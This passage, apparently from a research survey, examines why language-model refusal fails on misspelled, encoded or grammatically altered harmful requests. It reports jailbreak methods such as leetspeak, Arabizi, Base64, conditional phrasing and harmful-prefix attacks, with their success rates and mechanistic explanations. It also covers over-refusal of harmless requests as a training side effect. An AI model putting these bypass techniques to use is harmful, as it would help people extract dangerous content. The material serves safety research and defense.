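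The experiment also included no harmless requests, so some of the new refusals could reflect general caution about text that needs decoding. When Zhang and colleagues placed unaltered text in a prompt describing it as encoded, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 11% to 12%. General caution probably doesn't explain most of Bin Safi's ITRANS gains, because the same procedure raised refusal of Arabizi by less than 3 points on average.

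### Where the remaining refusals come from

Models still refuse some respelled requests. To test whether these refusals use the normal mechanism, Bin Safi computed the refusal direction from requests in native script and removed it while the model answered respelled requests it had previously refused. If the refusals depend on that direction, removing it should make the model comply. As a control, Bin Safi removed a random direction instead, which reversed none of the refusals.

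Only five combinations had enough refusals to test. The table lists them by the share of refusals reversed and also gives the percentage of all 200 respelled requests that the model addressed.

| Model and respelling | Requests addressed (%) | Refusals tested | Refusals reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Arabizi | 52 | 17 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Arabizi | 56 | 29 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Arabizi | 88 | 38 | 45 |
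| Gemma 2 9B, leetspeak | 90 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, leetspeak | 88 | 46 | 0 |

Bin Safi divides these results into two cases. When a model can read little of a respelling, most requests never trigger the native mechanism, which produces the few refusals that occur. When a model reads the respelling well, something other than the single native direction produces the refusals. Safety training in more scripts would therefore help mainly in the second case.

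The boundary is less clear than this division suggests. Bin Safi places Gemma 3 27B on Arabizi in the low-reading regime, although it addressed 88% of the requests. In the table, the native direction seems to matter gradually less as models address more requests, but this trend is tentative because it rests on only five combinations from four models.

The leetspeak results also need a plain English baseline. Removing the English direction from Llama 3.2 3B reversed only 22% to 30% of its refusals of plain English requests, so the effect was weak even without leetspeak. For Gemma 2 9B, the baseline depends on the measurement. Measured by a search for refusal wording, removal reversed 93.5% of refusals in plain English and 25.5% in leetspeak. But in a separate test at a neighbouring layer, where a model judged the replies, only 26% of the plain English refusals turned into compliance, about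 the same as the 29% for leetspeak in the table.

Some evidence suggests that the refusal mechanism is intact but doesn't receive the right input. Bin Safi copied the residual-stream vector at the last position of a native-script request into the run on the respelled version. This could restore refusal, and a vector from an unrelated harmful request worked about as well as one from the matching request. The mechanism therefore seems to respond to a general signal that isn't specific to one request. However, the copied vector may already contain the tendency to refuse, so the experiment can't show where the respelled request lost its signal.

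### Do better readers comply more?

If misreading prevents harmful answers, models that read respelled text better could give more harmful answers. Bin Safi's results are limited evidence of this. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model tested, addressed more Arabizi requests than any other model and had the highest rate of specific harmful content for Arabizi, at 4.0%. The other nine models ranged from 0% to 1.5%.

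That 4.0% is 8 replies out of 200, and the same model refused the most Arabizi requests (74%). Its refusals were no less reliable once it had read the request. Specific harmful replies made up about 4.5% of the requests it addressed (4.0 / 88), compared with about 8% for Qwen3-8B (1.5 / 18), though Qwen's figure rests on just three harmful replies. The model seems to have given more harmful replies because it could read more of the requests. The ITRANS results don't follow model size either, since Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, at 4.5%, and Gemma 3 27B had 2.0%.

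Evidence from other kinds of input is mixed. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), models that understood Nigerian Pidgin better gave fewer harmful replies (a correlation of −0.76), but in Yoruba, which most of the models understood badly, the correlation was weakly positive (0.25). *SpeechJBB* (2026) found that worse comprehension doesn't always mean less harm. When speakers mixed two languages, models complied with fewer harmless requests (55.7%, down from 70.9%) but more harmful ones (20.9%, up from 16.4%), whereas misreading alone would have reduced compliance with both.

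Whether a model refuses a harmful request it understands may depend on how its developer trained it to respond. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on harmful spoken requests paired with first-person video, like the input to smart glasses. A request counted as understood if the model could correctly answer separate questions about the intended action and the resulting harm. Overall, the models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't. Google's Gemini 3 Flash understood 70.7% of requests but refused only about half of those, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 understood 82.8% and refused 88% of those.

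These commercial models can recognize harm when questioned and still not refuse the request, even though they understand most requests. But the requests were in ordinary speech, not altered spelling, and understanding was again tested separately from the replies. Bin Safi tested respelled text only on fairly small open models, and notes that frontier models may recover the meaning of more requests and also refuse more.

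## Was safety training given too narrow a range of text?

Experiments with grammar show that narrow training data can make refusal depend on how a request is phrased. The evidence for misspelled text is less direct, and narrow training data doesn't explain much of the pattern in when refusal fails.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalization alongside another explanation, *competing objectives*. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some prompts bring these goals into conflict. More safety data wouldn't fully remove the conflict, because it comes from the training objectives themselves. A misspelling adds no instruction that could compete with refusal, so mismatched generalization is the more natural explanation for why refusal fails on misspelled and garbled requests.

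Safety examples are far fewer than pretraining texts, and most are cleanly written. Suppose every harmful request in the safety data is in clean English. A model could then learn to refuse all harmful requests or only those in clean English. Both rules fit the safety examples perfectly, so the examples don't determine which one the model learns. A model that learned the narrower rule would still understand a misspelled harmful request from its pretraining, and would answer it.

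This shows only that refusal could fail to carry over to noisy text. Fine-tuning also teaches models to answer in fluent English, and Zheng and colleagues found that this behavior does carry over to unusual token splits. Refusal also carried over fairly well when Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests to two leading models of 2023. GPT-4 refused 84% of them in leetspeak, down from 94% in clean text, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused all of them in both forms.

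### Does the gap grow with ability?

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models could make the problem worse. A more capable model can read more forms of text, and each new form is a potential gap unless safety training covers it. Their evidence comes from requests written in Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters and digits. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of the 32 requests and on-topic answers to 3%. The more capable GPT-4 gave no unclear replies and answered 34% on topic.

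But refusals rose as well, from 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 66% for GPT-4. Excluding unclear replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one of three requests and GPT-4 answered 11 of 32, about the same proportion. Three requests are too few for a reliable comparison, but there is no sign in this test that refusal became less reliable once the model could read the text. Bin Safi's largest model fits the same pattern, since it refused more Arabizi requests than any other model and also complied with more.

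The scale argument therefore works better as a warning about the total number of harmful answers than as a claim about how often a model refuses requests it understands. It also applies to separate safety filters. A filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it, so Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

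### When refusal depends on grammar

Changing a request's grammar is a cleaner test of narrow training than misspelling it, because every word stays intact and the model can easily read the result. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 100 harmful requests from the imperative (the form of a command) into seven other grammatical forms. The harmless request "Write a recipe for bread" might become the conditional "If someone wanted to bake bread, what recipe would they follow?"

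They tested 16 chat models from eight families and counted a request as a failure if the model complied harmfully in at least one of ten replies. Every model failed most often on conditional requests. The failure rate for these was higher than for imperatives by 15 percentage points in the most robust model and by 71 in the least robust. The larger model had the bigger gap in three of the eight families, so size did not reliably protect against the problem.

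The models still seemed to detect the harm. Klerings and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal vectors for imperative requests, then tested it on requests in other grammatical forms. Its accuracy at separating harmful requests from similar-looking harmless ones was modest, about 70% where guessing would give 50%, but it stayed roughly constant across the forms while refusal fell.

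To test whether grammar itself affects refusal, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a residual-stream vector into a small number of active features. In Gemma 2 2B, they found an early-layer feature that responds to imperatives. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful non-imperative request it had previously answered. Random features at the same strength made it refuse only 18% of those requests.

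Weakening the feature had much less effect. The model stopped refusing 23 of 100 harmful imperative requests that it normally refused, and it complied harmfully with only 8. Apparently, the model can still refuse without the usual grammatical cue if it recognizes that a request is harmful. The cue is also not enough by itself to cause refusal. Strengthening the feature turned only 49% to 66% of answers to harmless but dangerous-sounding requests into refusals, and three other models refused at most 1% of everyday commands.

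Klerings and colleagues traced the dependence on grammar to training data. In the fine-tuning data of three open model families, 59% to 87% of prompts ended in an imperative sentence, depending on the family and training stage, and the rest ended in a question. They then fine-tuned three copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, varying only the safety examples, which made up about 1% of the data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that produced harmful compliance at least once in ten tries.

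| Form of the request | No safety examples | Imperative safety examples | Safety examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Declarative | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Nominalized (a noun phrase) | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Question, present tense | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Question, past tense | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Question, future tense | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Question, passive voice | 76 | 49 | 13 |

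Safety examples in the imperative helped with other forms, but not enough. Averaged over the seven other forms, the failure rate fell from 70% with no safety examples to 47% with imperative ones and 10% with mixed ones. The effect was most extreme for conditionals, where imperative examples helped almost not at all and mixed examples cut the failure rate from 85% to 8%. General abilities barely changed.

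With the mixed examples, however, failures on imperative requests rose from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because the model saw fewer imperative refusals, while the other 99% of its training data still mostly rewarded it for following commands. Swapping clean safety examples for misspelled ones might similarly weaken refusal of clean requests. Adding noisy examples without removing clean ones would avoid part of that risk.

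This is good evidence that a narrow range of safety examples can cause refusal to fail on text the model understands. It doesn't show that spelling works like grammar, since heavy noise can also stop a model from reading the request.

### Refusal can also spread too far

Safety training can teach a model to refuse because of harmless parts of a request. To study this, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, asked GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from requests in a safety dataset and keep everything else. One of the resulting requests was for a legal way to retrieve office documents from a filing cabinet. The researchers call the harmless parts that remain *refusal triggers*.

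They also produced three rewrites of each trigger. Level 1 changed the wording but kept all the people, objects and actions. Level 2 could drop one of these, and level 3 could drop several, as in "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment." The table gives the percentage of these harmless requests that two models refused after safety training on a mix of harmful and harmless examples. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that answered most harmful requests before this training. For Llama 2, the researchers put a short agreeable opening before each refusal in the training data.

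| Request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Refusal fell as the requests moved further from the training data, which fits the idea that refusal depends on familiar cues. But the level 1 rewrites, which changed the wording, lowered refusal by less than one percentage point, while removing content lowered it much more. At least in this experiment, refusal depended more on the subject matter than on the exact words. If the same were true of misspellings, a model that could still identify the subject should usually still refuse.

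The choice of harmless examples strongly affected how often the model refused harmless requests. When Xue and colleagues trained the Llama 3 model with about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless examples, it refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems. With 248 harmless examples based on the triggers, it refused 1%. The share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, still far below the 85.7% before this training. These figures come from a search for refusal phrases, so they don't show how harmful the other replies were.

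Safety training can teach a model a rule that is too narrow, as in mismatched generalization, or far too broad, as when a model refuses mathematics problems. Both can happen when the training examples don't separate harm from other features of the text. Training a model to refuse harmful noisy text therefore requires harmless noisy examples too, or the model may learn to refuse everything with odd spelling.

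### Do safety datasets already contain typos?

People often make typos, so safety data might already include plenty of them. In *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, 9% of freely typed queries contained spelling errors. *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts by programmers, estimates about one typo for every eight prompts. That figure is rough, because a manual check of 200 suspected errors found that only 33% to 40% were real. If one in ten prompts has a typo, about 5,000 of every 50,000 requests from ordinary users would contain one.

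Much of the text in safety datasets comes from other sources, however. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open datasets for evaluating and improving safety, found that about half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 18% used templates, in which a program fills gaps in fixed sentences. Language models wrote all the text in about a fifth of the 102 datasets released since 2023.

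Large training sets rely heavily on such text. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, which contains 50,050 direct harmful requests written by GPT-4 and paired with refusals from GPT-3.5. It also contains 82,728 harmful prompts that disguise the request with tactics collected from real conversations. The training data in *WildGuard* (2024) combines synthetic prompts with samples from older datasets written by human annotators.

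Language models usually spell correctly unless told otherwise, so the direct requests in these datasets probably contain few accidental typos. The disguised and human-written prompts may contain more. Counting the misspellings would give better evidence than relying on the prompts' origins. The datasets used for commercial models could also differ from these.

The objection is more convincing for ordinary typos than for rarer kinds of noise. Even a dataset full of everyday mistakes would contain little ITRANS and few words with invisible characters. If typical safety data includes some typos, mismatched generalization predicts that light typos should do little damage to refusal and unfamiliar spelling systems should do more. The results so far roughly match. In David and colleagues' experiment, typos caused a net loss of only three refusals in 294 pairs of replies, whereas Arabizi removed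 most refusals in Bin Safi's. But light typos also leave more of the text readable and more of its tokens intact, so the other explanations predict the same difference.

### Safety examples during pretraining

If refusal is too narrow because safety training is small and comes late, adding safety examples during pretraining might help. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using models of 1.7 billion parameters, each pretrained on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web text to explain why it was harmful, and turned the worst of it into conversations in which a model refuses. Some versions also included a special marker for harmful content.

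The researchers introduced this material to one model at the start of pretraining, to a second after 20% of pretraining, and to a third after 60%. The second and third models saw only safe text until then, and a fourth saw only safe text throughout. All four later received the same fine-tuning, including ordinary safety training.

With normal text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe. Further training on mathematics tends to erode refusal, and the model that started at 20% resisted this best. Average scores on general tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that started earliest scored highest. Starting earlier also slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests.

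Early exposure to safety material can therefore make refusal more durable, as mismatched generalization would lead us to expect. But the amount of exposure can't fully explain this, because the model that started at 0% saw the most safety material and wasn't the safest. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language first, and might otherwise pick up shallow safety rules.

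The best starting point also depended on how the model generated text. Starting at 0% was usually best with a method that discards draft replies likely to lead to the harmful-content marker. But against prompts with specially optimized endings, starting at 20% or 60% worked better with that method, and the starting point made no noticeable difference with normal generation.

None of these tests used misspelled requests. A language model wrote the safety material by rewriting web pages, so the material probably added new subjects and contexts but little variation in spelling. A more direct test would put the same refusals into pretraining in both clean and noisy forms, then measure refusal on a kind of noise that neither version contained.

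### Training for the same response to altered prompts

Consistency training addresses the gap more directly. If a model refuses a clean request, developers can use that behaviour as the target for an altered version of the same request. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. *Output training* records the model's reply to the clean prompt and fine-tunes it to give that reply to the altered prompt:

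loss = −log P(reply to clean prompt | altered prompt)

*Activation training* leaves the reply alone and brings the model's internal vectors for the two prompts closer together:

loss = average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h₀ comes from the original model, and the average covers every layer but only the final tokens that both prompts share. For training, the researchers kept 830 to 1,330 pairs in which the model refused the clean request but answered the altered one. The alterations included role play and added text but not misspellings.

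The table shows results for two Google models. The first two columns of numbers give the percentage of harmful prompts each model fulfilled in two test sets. The last two give the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts it answered.

| Model and training | Harmful, ClearHarm | Harmful, WildGuardTest | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
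| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output training | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation training | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, output training | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, activation training | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

Output training restored most of the missing refusals with about a thousand pairs, although some of the test prompts were altered in ways that also appeared in the training data. It also made models refuse more harmless prompts. The increase was largest for Gemini, which went from refusing about 2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts to 27%. That figure comes from only 105 prompts, and it overstates how often ordinary users would see such refusals because the prompts deliberately resemble attacks. Irpan and colleagues also left out the harmless examples that developers normally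 add to training to prevent these refusals.

Activation training was weaker but usually had smaller downsides. The two methods seem to work differently. In a related experiment on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user, output training made Gemma 3 4B more consistent while its internal vectors for the clean and altered prompts moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to respond to both prompts alike without processing them the same way.

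How well the training carries over to new alterations may depend on whose replies the model learns from. In Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, output training on fixed replies tended to make models memorize the surface forms in the training data. Their alternative has the model write its own reply to the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that reply as if it followed the clean prompt:

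difference at token t = log P(yₜ | altered prompt, earlier tokens) − log P₀(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

Training reduces this difference. If the model starts to comply with an altered harmful request, the frozen copy gives the compliant words a low probability, because it would have refused the clean version. Models trained this way resisted about 99% of attacks on new harmful requests, even when the attacker had practised against that model. They did better than models trained on fixed replies, and largely avoided the losses in general ability that fixed replies caused, which in one case reached 28 points on a mathematics test.

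Consistency training can have side effects beyond refusal. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* reports tests of seven methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced some kinds of misbehaviour but increased sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues, however, had reduced sycophancy by training on prompts designed for that purpose.

For noisy text, each pair would contain a clean request and a misspelled one. The refusals seem essential, since training on harmless retokenized prompts alone barely helps. Consistency training would also work best on noisy text the model can read. If the model can't tell harmful Arabizi from harmless Arabizi, training it to refuse the harmful requests would probably teach it to refuse Arabizi in general.

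### Why models still refuse some noisy requests

Mismatched generalization predicts that refusal will fail on text outside the range of safety training, but it doesn't specify that range. In 2023, GPT-4 refused most leetspeak requests but answered a few. In Maddula's tests, look-alike letters turned some refusals into harmful compliance and had the reverse effect on other requests. If only the forms of text in the training data mattered, requests with the same kind of noise should mostly get the same result.

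The grammar experiments suggest one possible answer. Klerings and colleagues compare refusal to a soft version of an AND gate, a circuit that switches on only when all its inputs are on. As a simplified illustration, suppose a model refuses when

strength of harm signal + strength of familiar form > 1

A clean request with a harm signal of 0.8 and a familiarity of 0.4 scores 1.2, so the model refuses. If noise cuts the familiarity to 0.1, the score drops to 0.9 and the model no longer refuses. With the same noise, a more blatant request with a harm signal of 1.1 scores 1.2, so the model still refuses.

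This would explain why the same kind of noise affects some requests and not others, and why a small edit can change whether a model refuses a borderline request. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether, among noisy requests that a model reads correctly, refusals persist more often when the clean version has a stronger harm signal. The idea wouldn't explain the many off-topic replies in Bin Safi's experiment, or the cases in which noise makes a model more cautious.

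## Does refusal depend too much on the first words of the reply?

Refusal may depend on how the reply begins as well as on how the request is written. If safety training mainly teaches a model to open with "I'm sorry", anything that changes the opening could change the rest of the reply too. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use the term *shallow safety alignment* for fine-tuning that changes the model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens of the reply.

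### What safety training changed

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, using 330 harmful requests. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base models, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests. When the researchers started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretraining had already made the models unlikely to help after a refusal opening. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making that opening likely.

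To check whether it had taken this shortcut, the researchers gave each pair of models the same prewritten harmful answers. At every position k, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

D(k) = sum over all tokens v of P_chat(v) × ln [P_chat(v) / P_base(v)]

Both probabilities depend on the request and on the part of the answer before position k. D is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the models agree. If there were only two possible tokens, and the chat model gave the first a 90% chance and the base model gave it 10%, D would be 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76. In both families, D was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models continued it much as the base models would.

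Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has started complying. People who write example replies don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the harmful text that would be penalized.

Qi and colleagues therefore built the missing examples from 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model trained on the refusal alone, and half the time on the refusal placed after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Before this training, the Llama chat model gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time when the researchers started its reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they started it with 40. After the training, these rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's score on ordinary instructions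 fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The training also helped when nobody had written the start of the reply for the model. Before the training, changing only the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words produced harmful replies to 54.9% of requests. The new examples cut this to 11.3%. Those settings don't change the request, so a shallowly trained model can fail to refuse even when it reads every word correctly.

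### How a small shift can change a whole reply

Suppose a model has only two possible openings, a refusal and a compliant one, and the refusal scores g units higher. The standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

With g = 2, the model refuses 88% of the time. If noise lowers the refusal score by 3 units, g becomes −1 and the model refuses only 27% of the time. In a purely shallow model, nothing later in the reply corrects this. In a deeper one, the model might turn back to refusal with some probability c after a compliant opening, so that

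P(refusal in the end) = P(refusal opening) + P(compliant opening) × c

With c = 0.9, the same noisy request would still end in refusal 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.9 ≈ 93% of the time.

The effect of a shift also depends on the starting gap. For a request with g = 6, the same 3-unit shift lowers refusal only from 99.8% to 95.3%. These numbers are invented, but Liu and colleagues found that letter swaps shrink the measured gap at the first token. The example shows how a modest change in that gap can turn a full refusal into an answer for some requests but not others.

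Shallow alignment doesn't explain why noise lowers the refusal score. The cause could be a narrow range of safety examples, unfamiliar tokens or misreading, and shallow alignment would amplify any of them. It also doesn't explain the off-topic replies that dominated Bin Safi's results. Moreover, alignment is not purely shallow in every model. When Liu and colleagues suppressed Qwen3-4B's stock refusals, the model mostly gave warnings instead.

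Noisy text could make shallow alignment a bigger problem. Zhuo and colleagues' results suggest that models sometimes read such text better after they have started to write. A model might therefore begin its reply before it has worked out that the request is harmful, and then fail to act on what it learns. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some support for the idea that models fail to act on what they learn. As a harmful reply gets longer, the model's internal vectors become easier to tell apart from those for a harmless reply. But the difference is clear mainly when researchers insert the marker tokens that normally open the model's turn, and it is much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply.

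### Does deeper refusal help with altered requests?

Safety training can affect text further into the reply than it did in 2024. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training order made three models suppress unsafe text more strongly at almost every position. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

If shallow alignment is the main reason that refusal fails on altered requests, deeper training should fix those failures too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this, although on requests written as computer code rather than misspelled. It compares ordinary refusal training with two additions to it. The first is Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. The second removes the refusal direction from the model's internal vectors at randomly chosen layers and positions during training, while still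 requiring the model to refuse, so the model has to find other ways to produce a refusal.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got past each model. "Bad start" means that the reply already began with harmful text.

| Model | Bad start: refusal training | Bad start: with recovery examples | Bad start: with both additions | Code: refusal training | Code: with recovery examples | Code: with both additions |
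|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 82.7 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 58.8 | 46.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 0.0 |

Recovery examples nearly eliminated failures after a bad start in all four models. They did little to reduce failures on requests in code, and in Mistral they coincided with more of them. On Llama 3, Xie and colleagues also tried the random removal without the recovery examples. Failures on requests in code fell to 5.2%, but failures after a bad start stayed at 83.7%. So the two weaknesses are largely separate, at least in this model, and teaching a model to recover from a bad opening is probably not enough to make it refuse requests in an unfamiliar form. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, who worked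 on the 2024 study, likewise describes deeper alignment as necessary but not sufficient.

The random removal also helped in other languages. With both additions, Llama 3's failure rate fell from 20–29% to below 1% in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, though the method added no training data for those languages. Some of this may be indiscriminate caution, since the same model refused 29.0% of 200 harmless prompts, compared with 20.0% for the model trained with recovery examples alone. Removing the direction at every opportunity instead of half the time raised that rate to 49.5%. The researchers report no separate rate for harmless requests in code or in the five languages, where overcaution would matter most. The method also doesn't work everywhere, as Mistral's 73.5% on code shows.

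### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model can think through a request before it answers, so it doesn't have to choose between refusing and complying at its first token. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early attempt to use this reasoning for safety. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then put the relevant safety rules in the prompt, had a model write reasoning that referred to them, and removed the rules from the prompts before fine-tuning on the results. This taught the model to recall the rules without seeing them in the prompt. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded replies that followed the rules.

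It is less clear whether reasoning models really deliberate about refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. In all four models tested, answers from the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers to the same prompt did overall, so the reasoning did affect the outcome.

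Yamaguchi and colleagues then took prompts on which different chains of thought led to different results and looked for the point where the outcome settled. In a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, the first sentence of the reasoning often decided the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's dependence on its first words had moved from the answer to the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome settled more gradually.

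Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that much of the outcome is predictable even earlier. In four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, they trained a linear probe on the internal vector at the first token of reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%, while the first word alone had almost no predictive value.

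They also cut the reasoning off partway, sampled eight answers from each fragment and measured how much the answers disagreed:

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The result is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight answers agree. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, average disagreement was already below 0.2, about the level of a 95-to-5 split. The text often seemed to change its mind after that, but about 74% of these apparent reversals came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

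The two studies used different kinds of prompts, which helps reconcile their findings. Yamaguchi and colleagues located the decision only on prompts chosen because the reasoning mattered, whereas Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad set, including many prompts that a model could decide on immediately.

Letting models reason didn't reliably make them safer, either. When Ri and colleagues switched reasoning on, between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. When the outcome did change, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers in three Qwen3 models, from 30.9% to 41.5% in the largest.

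A refusal can also disappear at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to estimate how likely a model was to refuse at each point in its reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high through the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the marker tokens just before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Switching off about 3% of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Apparently, the poorly aligned models recognized the harm, but a few attention heads then suppressed the refusal.

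Even when models are trained to reason about safety, whether they refuse a harmful request still depends a good deal on chance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on safety reasoning written by other reasoning models and sampled eight replies to each harmful request. For many requests where a single sampled reply had been unsafe, more than half of the eight replies were safe.

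### Does restating the request restore refusal?

Bin Safi's decode-then-answer procedure put the request into familiar words before the model answered, and a model that reasons can do this for itself. In an example from OpenAI, its o1 model received a harmful request in a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its reasoning, o1 wrote the request out in plain English, compared it with the safety rules and refused. This is one selected example, so it shows that restating can lead to refusal but not how often it does.

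The most relevant results on noisy text come from Maddula, who found that the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B responded safely to nearly all leetspeak requests, and from Jamil and Rafi, who found that reasoning models did better on romanized Urdu. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning, because these models also differ from the others in size and training.

*Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on and off. Its results suggest that reasoning may have helped the model resist lightly encoded requests but made it more likely to comply with heavily encoded ones. Perhaps reasoning improved the model's ability to decode requests more than its ability to refuse them.

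A model may be more likely to refuse a misspelled request if it first writes the request out in clean words. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found that 15 models usually refused harmful aims stated outright but refused far fewer that they had to infer. More reasoning narrowed this gap but did not close it. Restating a misspelled request makes it close to a stated aim, while a request that the model works out only as it composes an answer may be closer to an inferred one.

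According to *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), models can pick out unhelpful thoughts when asked to, but struggle to recover when researchers insert the same thoughts into their reasoning. A model that starts its reply by restating the request wrongly, with a harmless word in place of a harmful one, may therefore never correct the mistake.

Researchers could test this by giving one model clean and misspelled versions of the same harmful and harmless requests, with reasoning on and off, and checking whether each chain of thought restates the request correctly. If restating the request restores refusal, reasoning should increase refusals of misspelled harmful requests mainly when the chain of thought restates them correctly.

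### When reasoning training weakens refusal

Training a model to reason can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified this effect, and Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed up on it in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

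The models still recognized harm after the training, since a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. But a second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, became no better than always guessing the more common outcome. This kind of training could make a model better at working out what garbled text means, but less likely to refuse once it understands the request.

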